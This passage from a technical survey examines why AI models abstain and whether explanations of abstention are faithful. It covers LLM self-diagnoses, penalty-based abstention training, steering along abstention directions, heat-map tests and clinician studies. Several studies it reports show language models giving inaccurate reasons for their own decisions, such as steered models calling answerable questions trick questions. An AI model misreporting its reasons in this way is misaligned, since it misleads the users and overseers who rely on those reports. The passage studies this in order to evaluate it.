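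The second attempt was also easier than the first, because the new prompt told the model to pay more attention and said that the question "can be reasoned out". A model can also pick the right label without finding the proof. In one published example, the facts include that Jack is "either a human or a phone", and the conclusion is that he is a thing and an iPhone. Other facts imply that Jack is human, so the conclusion is false if "either … or" means that he can't be both. GPT-5.4-nano missed this step in its reasoning. It noted only that Jack might not be a phone, which supports "unknown", so it abstained. When it had to choose between "True" and "False", it correctly chose "False". But it may have guessed, as people tend to guess that a statement is false when they can't prove it.

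The datasets' labels are better evidence against the stated reason than the second attempt is. The correct answer to each of these problems is "True" or "False", so the model was wrong whenever it called one "objectively unanswerable", whether or not it could have found the answer.

A model's stated reason can be wrong about the question but still accurately describe why the model abstained. For example, a model that missed a step in the proof may have abstained because it treated the facts as insufficient. The two options did not include "I found no proof but may have missed one" or "I chose it because it was available". The prompt also required the model to say whether the conclusion was true, false or undetermined, so choosing "unanswerable" afterwards did little more than repeat the first answer.

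Still, the self-diagnosis barely helps someone decide whether to trust an abstention. Models gave "unanswerable" as the reason for at least 94.6% of their abstentions on questions that had an answer. Even if they gave it for every abstention on unanswerable questions, hearing it would raise the odds that a question was unanswerable by a factor of at most 1/0.946, or about 1.06.

The abstentions were more informative than the reasons. The models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time when it was the correct answer, compared with 34.5% when it was not.

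Ling and colleagues also replaced "Unknown" with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and the models chose it almost as often. They infer that the mere presence of an extra option triggers abstention. However, they still told the models to decide whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", so a model could reasonably work out that "Cerulean" meant "undetermined". One model wrote that it would use the substitute word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues also report that the models, which ran on a partner company's servers, performed very differently from the public versions.

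### Stated reasons under a penalty for errors

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would gain 1 point for a right answer, gain nothing for abstaining and lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore built the penalty into training with a method called Reinforced Hesitation, which gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer.

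If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is

p − λ(1 − p),

which is positive when p is above λ/(1 + λ). This is Chow's rule with an abstention loss of 1/(1 + λ). The model should answer only if p is above 0.5 when λ is 1, and above 0.91 when λ is 10.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of λ = 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the harder puzzles and 10% of the easier ones. The researchers then sorted 44 of the abstentions by the reasons given in the text.

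| Reason | Share of abstentions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time or effort | 59% | "This is taking too long" |
| Difficulty | 23% | "This is too hard for me" |
| A logical dead end | 14% | "This leads to contradiction" |
| Too many cases to check | 5% | "32 possibilities" |

The reasons were similar whether or not abstaining had avoided an error, so a user couldn't tell from the wording which abstentions were necessary. The sample is small, though, and the 14% comes from only six responses.

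The model's reasons for abstaining also changed with the penalty, λ. Most concerned time or effort when λ was 1 or 2, but the model cited difficulty more often when λ was 10. The reward depended on whether the model abstained, not on its explanation, so the change in wording was a side effect of training. Mohamadi and colleagues think it reflects greater caution about when to answer.

Responses longer than 4,096 tokens incurred a penalty half as large as that for a wrong answer, so the model had an incentive to stop before the limit. "Taking too long" could therefore be a fairly faithful reason if the model tended to give up close to the limit, but it would look more like a habitual phrase if the model gave up after a few hundred tokens.

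None of the four kinds of reason refers to the penalty, even though the penalty made the model abstain. On one puzzle, the model trained without a penalty was right in 86% of attempts, while the one trained with λ = 10 always abstained. If the second model had the same chance of being right, answering would have had an expected reward of 0.86 − 10 · 0.14 = −0.54, so abstaining would have been the better choice. The accurate reason would then have been "I am less than 91% sure" rather than "this is too hard for me".

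Mohamadi and colleagues consider logical dead ends the best-calibrated reason for giving up. But in these puzzles a contradiction is normally progress, because it rules out the assumption that led to it. A model that writes "this combination is invalid" and then gives up may have described its last step correctly without giving a good reason to stop.

Developers can also reward what a model writes after it abstains. *EARS* (2026) describes Abstain-R1, which trains models to abstain on underspecified requests and follow up with a clarification. This should make abstentions more useful, but a model that sensibly asks for a dog's weight may have abstained for some reason other than the missing weight.

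### Internal directions for different reasons

If a written reason can't be trusted, researchers can look for the reason in the model's internal features. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared three grounds for abstaining: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would be unsafe. For each, they made pairs of questions that differ as little as possible. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because several films have that name, while the same question about "the 2006 film" is clear. They averaged the model's features over 64 questions of each kind and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the features, much like the concepts described earlier.

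Shifting a model's features along a direction while the model is running tests whether that direction affects behaviour. In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, this made abstention more or less common, depending on which way the features were shifted. Shifts in random directions had no clear effect.

The three directions overlap only slightly. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It was 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.19 between missing knowledge and safety, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. These values are well above those for random directions, which were typically within 0.02 of zero.

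The directions for the three grounds have low similarity, which suggests that a monitor could help identify why a model is inclined to abstain, provided that it compares all three. A single shared direction could have shown at most that the model was inclined to abstain. With a similarity of 0.19, an input that shifts the features by 10 units along the safety direction also shifts the reading for missing knowledge by 1.9 units. A monitor that measured only missing knowledge could therefore identify the wrong reason.

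Ambiguity may be harder to detect than missing knowledge or safety concerns. In the middle layers, the features of questions that called for abstention because of missing knowledge separated fairly well from those of other questions. The separation was even better for safety but weaker for ambiguity.

The directions' effects on behaviour overlapped more than expected from the angles between them. Shifts along the missing-knowledge direction also changed abstentions over ambiguity and safety, and shifts along the safety direction also changed abstentions over missing knowledge and ambiguity. Shifts along the ambiguity direction changed abstentions over missing knowledge but not over safety. If a developer shifts a model along the missing-knowledge direction and an abstention disappears, this doesn't prove that missing knowledge caused it, because the same shift can remove abstentions with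 other causes.

The written reasoning changed along with the decision. Before one shift towards ambiguity, the model confidently gave a wrong date for "the bill" introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. After the shift, it wrote that the question was ambiguous and asked which bill the user meant. Itai and colleagues interpret this as the model coming to recognise the uncertainty. The shift might instead have made the model more likely to write about ambiguity, and this question happened to be ambiguous. The study tested only two small models, on questions built in the same way as those used to define the directions.

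In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) shifted the features of three models towards abstention on trivia questions that the models would otherwise have answered. After the shift, 88% to 93% of the responses were abstentions. One question asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The answer is Cleopatra, but one model wrote that there was no record of such a person, and another wrote that the question rested on a false premise.

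The stated reason also varied with the direction in which the features were shifted. Lim and colleagues gave a model a passage about a computer network that had installed a fast new link in February 1999, and asked what the network had installed that year. They shifted the features along three directions, each derived from a different kind of unanswerable question.

| Kind of question behind the direction | Reason the model wrote |
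|---|---|
| The text lacks the evidence | The text says nothing about such links in 1999 |
| The arithmetic problem has no solution | The question is too vague and has no context |
| The premise is false | It seems to be a trick question about a network that doesn't exist |

All three reasons are false, and the experimenters knew the real cause because they had created it. This is stronger evidence against written reasons than the self-diagnoses, where the cause was unknown. Still, the shift may have put the model into a state much like the one an unanswerable question produces, in which case the text would match that state but be wrong about the question. The examples were also selected and the intervention was artificial, so they don't show how often models give false reasons in ordinary use.

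### Why an image fits no class

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so a doctor could ask one why the lesion with ink beside it fits neither "benign" nor "malignant". The answer may be convincing even if it is wrong. In an example from *Believing without Seeing* (2025), a model wrongly labels the time of day in a photograph as noon and cites cues such as a clock on a building and the shadows. Someone who couldn't see the photograph would have little reason to doubt this explanation. A doctor who can see the lesion can confirm that the ink is there, but not that it caused the model to abstain.

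The satellite tests by Zhang and colleagues include abstentions in which the model had barely examined the evidence. On 41 answerable questions about what was on the ground, such as whether a forest had been cleared, the three models that had abstained correctly all 36 times also answered "insufficient evidence" in 46% to 67% of runs. In those runs, they typically took only two or three steps with their tools and usually viewed no images. When they answered, they were right in 85% to 98% of runs. The questions they answered may have been easier, but Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on nearly half of the questions that GPT-6 Astra always declined to answer.

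"Insufficient evidence" was therefore wrong about the satellite data as a whole, although it may have been true of the small part that the models had looked at. It was also the only way to abstain, so a model that stopped because the work would take too long had to give the same answer as one that had found only clouds.

Reasons that refer to unfamiliarity are even harder to check. Like CLIP, a model may have been trained on many things outside the listed classes, and *OODBench* (2026) argues that the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data is ill-defined for large vision-language models. A doctor can check "none of the listed classes fits" against the photograph and the list, but to check "this is unlike anything I was trained on" she would need the training data, which she can't inspect and the model can't search when it writes the sentence.

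*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses a text-based test that could help separate these reasons. It tests eight language models on the same multiple-choice questions twice, once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place, so abstaining is correct only the second time. A developer could do the same with an image by keeping the photograph and removing its correct class from the list. If the model abstains only after the class is removed, "the photograph is too blurred" can't be the whole reason, because the photograph hasn't changed.

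## Testing whether an explanation matches the decision

Removing the correct class from the list while keeping the photograph checks one kind of stated reason. Tests for other kinds of explanation change the input, the network's weights, the training data, or the connections between input and output, then check whether the explanation fits the result. Researchers designed most of these tests for explanations of labels, and some can give wrong results when the network abstains.

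### Removing the highlighted features

The most common test removes features in the order in which the explanation ranks them. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues apply it to uncertainty in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*:

1. They compute the input's uncertainty and rank its features by their weight in the explanation.
2. They replace the top feature with something uninformative. In images they blur the area, and in tables they draw a new value based on the training data.
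3. They compute the uncertainty again and move on to the next feature.
4. They plot the uncertainty against the number of features removed and measure the area under the curve, averaged over many inputs.

A smaller area is better, because removing the features that caused the uncertainty should lower it quickly.

Suppose a classifier's uncertainty about a photograph of a lesion is 0.60. Removing the ink lowers it by 0.25, removing a shadow by 0.15, removing the skin texture by 0.03 and removing the lesion's border by 0.02. The table compares two explanations that rank these features differently.

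| Features removed | Ink, shadow, skin, border | Border, skin, shadow, ink |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Two | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Three | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Four | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Averaged over the four removals, the uncertainty is 0.22 for the first explanation and 0.42 for the second. A random order would give 0.32 on average, so the second explanation is worse than chance. If the system abstains when uncertainty is above 0.3, removing only the ink doesn't end the abstention, even though the ink is the largest cause of it. A test that recorded only whether the system abstained would miss the ink's effect.

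*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) uses two related measures for text classifiers. Sufficiency measures whether the output stays the same when only the top features remain, and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when they are removed. For an abstention, sufficiency would show whether the ink and shadow are enough to cause it, and comprehensiveness would show whether it depends on them. On six text datasets, only Hase and colleagues' own search method consistently found better explanations than a random search using the same amount of computation. LIME and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, did not.

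### When removal makes the input unfamiliar

As with LIME, covering the ink with a grey square can make the photograph even less familiar. Suppose the square adds 0.35 to the uncertainty. Covering the ink then raises the score from 0.60 to 0.60 − 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.70, even though the explanation identified the right feature. A grey square over the shadow might add only 0.05, because that area is already grey, and the score would fall to 0.60 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.50. An explanation that ranked the shadow above the ink would then do better on the test.

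Replacing part of an image with an unfamiliar patch can distort tests of explanations, and this problem is worse for abstentions than for labels. When researchers test an explanation of the label "malignant", the patch itself will often lower the class probability. The test counts that drop as success, so it tends to be too generous. When they test an explanation of an abstention, removing the right feature should lower the uncertainty score, but the unfamiliar patch tends to raise it, so a good explanation can fail.

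Hase and colleagues discuss whether such results are wrong. For a particular trained network, replacing the features was the only thing that changed the output. But they argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from its training data. When an altered input is unlike any training example, the output also depends on accidents such as the network's random initial weights. For instance, a classifier trained on single words has learned nothing about a mask symbol that later replaces a word.

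Which explanation method scores best can also depend on what replaces the highlighted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking depended heavily on whether the replacement was noise, a single colour, a local average or something else.

They show that this happens even with a linear model. In the earlier example, capital is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with 10,000 in the first investment and 100 in the second. Setting an investment to zero lowers the total by 10,500 or 1,000, so an explanation that ranks the first investment higher scores better on this test. Adding 1 to an investment raises the total by 1.05 or 10, so the opposite ranking scores better on a test that adds small amounts. Picard and colleagues prove that gradient-times-input is among the best methods when the test sets inputs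 to zero, and that the plain gradient is among the best when the test adds random noise.

They also measured how much information each replacement removed and how far the altered images were from familiar ones in the network's feature space. None of the common replacements did well on both measures.

### Attempts to repair the removal test

One remedy is to fill the gap with realistic content, as *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) does by using a generative model to paint over the highlighted area. Its test separated attribution methods from a random choice of pixels more clearly than older tests did. When it disagreed with those tests, people overwhelmingly preferred the explanation it ranked first. But people's preferences are evidence that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the classifier's decision, and Picard and colleagues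 found that painting over the gap did not solve the problem. A generative model might replace the ink with clean skin, which would be ideal, but it might also redraw part of the lesion.

Picard and colleagues instead construct a replacement image for each network that makes the features in the second-to-last layer zero. This removed information while keeping inputs more familiar to the network than existing replacements did. It may still be unsuitable for a detector that measures distance in those features, because an all-zero feature vector can be far from every class average.

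Developers can also make altered inputs familiar to a classifier by training it on them. ROAR (remove and retrain) retrains the classifier after each round of removal. Hase and colleagues object that this method can only be used to evaluate large sets of explanations together. They trained one network on two versions of each text, one complete and one with 50% to 95% of the words removed at random, and kept the same label for both. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average, and the network performed much better on shortened texts.

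Both methods cause problems for networks that abstain. A network trained on photographs with grey squares will probably stop treating the squares as unfamiliar, so it may abstain on different inputs from the network the developer wanted to explain. Training a network on texts that keep their labels after losing most of their words also rewards it for answering when information is missing, which may be when it should abstain.

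An easier precaution is to cover control areas of the same size. In the example, a grey square over the ink raises the uncertainty by only 0.10. One over ordinary skin would raise it by 0.32, if the square itself again adds 0.35. The difference of 0.22 is evidence that the ink contributed to the uncertainty. But the comparison only works if the square itself has about the same effect in both places, which was not true of the shadow.

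Removal tests also suggest that explanations are less faithful for uncertain predictions. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* removed the features that SHAP ranked as important. Predictions shifted clearly when epistemic uncertainty was low but hardly at all when it was high. The paper concludes that SHAP did not reliably find the important features of uncertain inputs. However, no feature may have had much influence on those predictions, in which case even a perfect ranking would have produced small shifts.

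### Randomising the weights

An explanation that reflects what a network learned should change when that learning is erased. Researchers test this by replacing the last layer's weights with random numbers and comparing the new heat map with the original. They then randomise the earlier layers one by one, back to the input, and repeat the comparison each time. If the map stays the same, it can't reflect what the randomised layers had learned.

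In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) ran this test on a network trained on ImageNet. Guided backpropagation and several related methods, which modify how the output is traced back through the network, gave nearly the same maps after the higher layers were randomised.

Ignoring the last layer would be a serious fault in a method for explaining abstentions. In a network that learned to abstain, the abstain output and the "malignant" output share every layer except the last, so the method would give a doctor the same map for both. For a detector added after training, developers could extend the test by randomising the detector's own parameters, such as the class means in a Mahalanobis score.

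Passing this test is only weak evidence of faithfulness. A map can change whenever the weights do and still highlight the wrong features.

### Planting a cause

Researchers can also train a network to rely on a feature they have chosen, as in the smudge experiment, and check whether the explanation identifies it. Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. To confirm that the network had learned to use the backgrounds, they tested it on backgrounds without animals, and it classified 97% of them correctly. They needed this test because a map that highlighted the animal could have been accurate if the network had ignored the backgrounds.

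Adebayo and colleagues compared the heat maps with an ideal map that put all the weight on the background, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. Thirteen of the fifteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. Scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.98 when they weighted the ideal map by the method's own map of the background alone. They conclude that the methods can identify this kind of fault, but the higher scores are weaker evidence than they look because the weighting means each method is partly compared with itself.

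The heat-map methods did not detect wrong training labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network with 10% of the labels changed, then compared its maps of the mislabelled images with those from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99. A heat map is therefore unlikely to reveal that a network abstains because doctors labelled similar lesions inconsistently.

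A planted cause, such as a square or a uniform background, is usually simpler than a natural one. A method that finds the planted cause may still miss a natural one, such as a combination of dim light and an unusual skin tone.

### Restricting what can influence the output

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, take the opposite approach and make it impossible for parts of the input to matter. Their test, DiFull, has four steps:

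1. They arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid, choosing ones that the network classifies with a probability of at least 0.99.
2. They pass each photograph separately through the network's convolutional layers and give each its own copy of the final classification step.
3. They compute a heat map of the whole grid for one photograph's class output.
4. They divide the positive weight inside that photograph by the positive weight in the whole grid.

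The result is 1 if all the positive weight is in the right photograph and 0.25 if the weight is spread evenly. In DiFull, any weight outside the right photograph is definitely an error. In an ordinary grid it might not be, because a network detecting one breed of dog may use features of another dog in the next photograph. DiFull also avoids unfamiliar replacements, because it cuts connections instead of covering pixels.

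Rao and colleagues tested explanation methods on images with photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right, only one of which could affect the output. Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's features by their average gradients, highlighted both. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and averages the results, also gave weight to disconnected photographs. Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients were almost perfect because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. Covering one small area at a time also worked well.

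Gradient methods did much worse on ordinary grids, where the whole image could influence the output. Their maps of the input pixels put almost as much positive weight outside the correct photograph as inside it. A method can therefore score perfectly on DiFull, by giving no weight to pixels that cannot affect the output, and still misrank the pixels that can.

The tests covered only class outputs, but the same design could work for abstentions. A developer could place an inked photograph beside a clean one and compute the uncertainty from the clean one alone. If the explanation gave any weight to the ink, it would be wrong, however plausible it looked, because the ink could not have affected the uncertainty.

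### Eight measures for explanations of uncertainty

Schiller and colleagues combine feature removal with seven other measures. They start from Co-12, a list of twelve desirable properties of explanations, and adapt four of them to uncertainty.

Correctness is how well the explanation reflects how the model estimates uncertainty, and it is measured by removing features. Consistency is whether the same input gets the same explanation when the random seed changes. It is measured by cosine similarity, which compares the overall pattern of the weights the explanation gives to features, and by rank correlation, which compares their order. Continuity is how stable the explanation is under small changes to the input. Each input is altered slightly 50 times, and the score is the largest ratio of the relative change in the explanation to the relative change in the input. Compactness is whether the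 weight is concentrated on a few features, and it is measured by entropy.

They added a fifth property, conveyance, which is whether extra uncertainty shows up in the explanation where it should. One measure moves a feature four standard deviations from its mean and computes

(old rank − new rank) / old rank.

A feature that rises from fourth to first scores 0.75. The other two measures compare the explanation with a mathematical approximation of how uncertainty spreads through the network.

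Each feature's score is the variance of its weights across several versions of a network, made with either dropout, which switches off random neurons, or dropconnect, which switches off random weights. The table shows the dropconnect results for a set of wines described by 11 measurements. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs.

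| Measure | Better | LRP | Integrated gradients | Gradient-times-input | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness: area after removal | lower | 0.898 | 0.891 | 0.897 | 0.941 | 0.947 |
| Consistency: cosine similarity | higher | 0.976 | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.961 | 0.948 |
| Consistency: rank correlation | higher | 0.965 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.014 | 0.115 |
| Continuity: largest relative change | lower | 45.9 | 35.3 | 43.5 | 4.9 | 172.8 |
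| Compactness: entropy | lower | 1.689 | 1.624 | 1.567 | 2.375 | 2.357 |
| Conveyance: change in rank | higher | 0.715 | 0.695 | 0.702 | −0.501 | −2.011 |
| Conveyance: cosine similarity | higher | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.729 |
| Conveyance: rank correlation | higher | 0.976 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.119 |

SHAP ranked first on continuity and last or second to last on everything else. This may be because it spread the uncertainty almost evenly over the features: its entropy was 2.375, and eleven equal weights have an entropy of 2.40. An explanation that is always nearly even hardly changes from input to input, but it gives little information about any of them. This would also explain SHAP's high cosine similarity between runs, since two nearly even lists have almost the same weights even when the order of their features is random.

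Schiller and colleagues expected SHAP and LIME to do badly because both rely on random sampling, and the formula that turns varying weights into an explanation of uncertainty is valid only for methods that don't use it. The results are therefore not evidence against using LIME directly on an abstain output.

The results were different for handwritten digits, where Schiller and colleagues compared LRP, integrated gradients, gradient-times-input and a gradient version of SHAP. All four were almost perfectly consistent between runs. But when they inverted the colours of random patches, those patches fell in the ranking on average instead of rising. It is unclear whether the explanations failed or this kind of change is a poor test for images.

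Dropconnect did better than dropout on most measures. On the digits, for example, the area after removal (lower is better) was about 0.50 with dropconnect and 0.75 with dropout. The difference may not be due to dropconnect itself, because it was applied only to the last layer, while dropout was applied to several.

Schiller and colleagues reject using a single measure because the eight measures disagree and some work on one kind of data but not another. The ranking of methods by feature removal was similar from one wine to the next, with an average correlation of 0.845, but for digits the correlation was only 0.261. On the wines, the change in rank had correlations of −0.11 to 0.09 with the other two conveyance measures, although all three are meant to capture the same property. Schiller and colleagues also warn that removing features can itself add uncertainty, and they call for better measures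 of correctness. Their tests used 100 inputs from each of five splits of the two datasets and involved no users.

### Heat maps of unfamiliar inputs

A heat map can look reasonable even when the network was never trained on anything like the input. Adebayo and colleagues computed heat maps for pictures of clothes with a network trained on such pictures. They compared these with heat maps of the same pictures from networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet.

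For gradient-times-input, the maps looked alike, with a visual similarity between 0.64 and 0.72, but their rankings of the pixels by importance were almost uncorrelated, with a rank correlation within 0.003 of zero. Part of the resemblance probably comes from the method, which multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, so the shape of a shirt tends to appear whatever the network has learned. Guided backpropagation had a higher rank correlation, 0.51, for the network trained on digits. That doesn't show that its explanations are more reliable, since it also gave much the same maps when the higher layers were random.

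Adebayo and colleagues warn against judging saliency maps by eye. A doctor who sees a neat outline of a lesion, for example, can't conclude that the network recognised it. However, they tested maps that explain class outputs, so their results don't show how well these methods explain a detector's score.

Unfamiliar inputs might instead be detectable because their explanations are unstable. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) tested this with a classifier of disturbances in electricity supply. It measured how widely the explanations of each signal varied and used this spread to separate 104 segments of field recordings from 3,000 familiar signals. The uncertainty of the predictions separated them better, so the spread of the explanations is a poor replacement for an ordinary uncertainty score, at least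 on these recordings.

### Do faithful explanations help people?

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether explanations helped 1,150 people understand a classifier. As in the user study of CLUE, the measure was whether people could predict the classifier's labels. Participants saw five images with the classifier's labels and, in most groups, heat maps, then predicted its labels for seven new images without heat maps. They did this three times, and each person saw only one kind of explanation.

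Heat maps helped people predict a classifier's labels in two of three tasks. In the first, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. By the last round, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of its labels, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no maps. Three other methods helped significantly with a classifier of leaves. No method helped with a classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, where half of the images shown had been misclassified. The fox task is the closest of the three to abstention, because people most need an explanation when the classifier performs poorly.

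The researchers also scored each method's faithfulness by removing the highlighted pixels. The scores did not predict which methods helped, and if anything the higher-scoring methods were slightly less useful. This doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because there were only six methods and the scores depend heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps failed with the foxes because they show which parts of the image the classifier used, such as the ears, but not which features of those parts it used, such as their shape.

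In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw images, labels and heat maps, and rated whether each classifier was ready for sale. They rejected classifiers that gave wrong labels but were unsure about one that relied on backgrounds, even though most noticed that its heat maps highlighted unexpected areas. When the dogs belonged to breeds outside the training set, people again judged the classifier by its wrong labels. An abstaining system withholds its label, so people judging it would not have this clue.

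### Telling people that a system has abstained

Telling people that a model has deferred affects their decisions, even when the message gives no reason. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The model had deferred on all 80 photographs. Each person saw 20 with only a message saying so, 20 with only the model's prediction, 20 with both, and 20 with neither.

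People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. Seeing the prediction lowered accuracy on average, from 60.2% to 57.8%. On photographs the model got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Bondi and colleagues suggest that being told of a deferral made people concentrate harder, but they did not test this.

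Bondi and colleagues' results raise a problem for explanations of abstentions, because these explanations often reveal the withheld label. A heat map of the evidence for "malignant" or a list of melanoma patterns shows the doctor which diagnosis the system was closer to giving. The researchers did not test explanations, and they doubt that their exact results would hold for other tasks or for experts.

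Telling clinicians only that the model deferred to them did harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians the records of patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination, each with its own treatment. When a prediction was likely to be harmful, one group saw it and the other saw only "the model defers to you". The table shows how the clinicians did on these conditions.

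| Information shown | Treatment decisions that were right | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Mostly wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read a deferral on pneumonia as a sign that the patient did not have it, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not mean this. Clinicians may also have given more weight to the conditions that still had predictions. That could not happen in the Serengeti study, which asked only one question per photograph. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who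 had.

Giving a reason might keep clinicians from taking an abstention to mean that disease is absent. For example, "The X-ray is too blurred to judge" makes it clearer that pneumonia remains possible. But few studies, if any, have tested how clinicians respond to abstentions that come with reasons. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Uncertainty-Aware and Abstention-Enabled Acute Ischemic Stroke* (2026) describes a system that highlights areas of brain scans and explains when uncertainty led it to abstain. The paper presents the system as transparent to clinicians, but transparency alone would not show that the explanations improve their decisions.

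Evidence from explanations of ordinary advice is discouraging. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. It cites experiments on skin diagnosis in which explanations, including some written by language models, made lay people more likely to follow wrong advice. Experienced doctors were better at resisting the wrong advice.

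People's view of their own expertise also affects how they respond to abstentions. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make financial decisions with an AI adviser. For one group, the adviser withheld advice on some decisions and explained its general policy of advising selectively. People in this group who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they did get, while others tended to accept less. Because the researchers chose the abstentions at random and kept the quality of the advice the same, the difference came from how people reacted to a selective adviser.

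A test of whether faithful reasons help clinicians could build on the study by Jabbour and colleagues. One group of clinicians would see only that the model had deferred, a second would also see the true reason, and a third would also see a plausible but false reason. If the true and false reasons reduced missed treatments equally, the benefit would come from having a reason, whether or not it was faithful.

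## When unfamiliarity is not the real cause

An explanation can correctly show what lowered a photograph's familiarity score and still mislead a doctor, because something other than unfamiliarity may have lowered it. This is usually an unintended result of how the detector works, but an operator could also cause it on purpose.

### Red ink, black ink and the colour of a lesion

Anthony and colleagues found that the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, although neither was in the training images. They argue that detectors catch a mark more easily when it resembles the region the classifier uses to choose a label, here the reddish-brown lesion. They call this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after an experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts and often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

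Here, resemblance to the most important part of the training images made unfamiliar images easier to detect. Researchers usually assume that unfamiliar images are harder to detect the more they resemble the training data.

Anthony and colleagues labelled the marks in 11,355 images by colour and tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks, including skin photographs, chest X-rays and factory products. For the skin photographs, they counted a colour as similar if its average red, green and blue values were close to those of a typical lesion. In tests with ink and with coloured reference charts beside the lesion, 37 of the 40 methods had a lower average AUROC for dissimilar colours than for similar ones. The average drop was 7.1 percentage points for feature-based methods and 1.5 points for methods based on the classifier's outputs.

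The figure for red ink is weaker evidence than the overall pattern, because only 22 images contained red ink and no other colour, compared with 1,481 for purple and 839 for black. The difference between red and green ink was consistent across 25 trained networks, but training more networks does not make up for having so few images. The gap was much smaller in the larger sample of charts, where the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.967 for similar colours and 0.954 for dissimilar ones.

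One of the largest gaps in AUROC between similar and dissimilar colours is hard to interpret. On pictures of metal nuts, a nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.710 for ink similar in colour to the nuts and 0.369 for ink of the other colour. But there were only eight images of each ink colour, and the two were almost equally far from the colour of the nuts, at distances of 41 and 45.

### Changing only the colour

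Images with charts of different colours might also differ in other ways. For example, a clinic that uses red charts might have an unusual camera. To rule this out, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts digitally and kept their texture. The table shows the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score before and after recolouring.

| Charts | Original colour | New colour |
|---|---|---|
| Red, orange and yellow, recoloured black | 0.967 | 0.938 |
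| Green, blue, black and grey, recoloured like a lesion | 0.954 | 0.961 |

Both changes were small but in the predicted direction. They were larger for a detector that uses the overall size of the features. Its AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.465 when the reddish charts became black.

In a second test, Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, then added small squares of varying brightness to new X-rays. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 6.31% lower on average for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When they darkened the heart in every X-ray and trained new networks, the AUROC was instead 4.28% lower for the brightest squares. This reversal is the best evidence that the effect depends on the region the classifier uses.

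### Shifts that hardly count

Anthony and colleagues suggest that the colour of a mark mainly shifts the features in directions where familiar images already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis score gives little weight to such shifts because it measures distance in units of normal variation.

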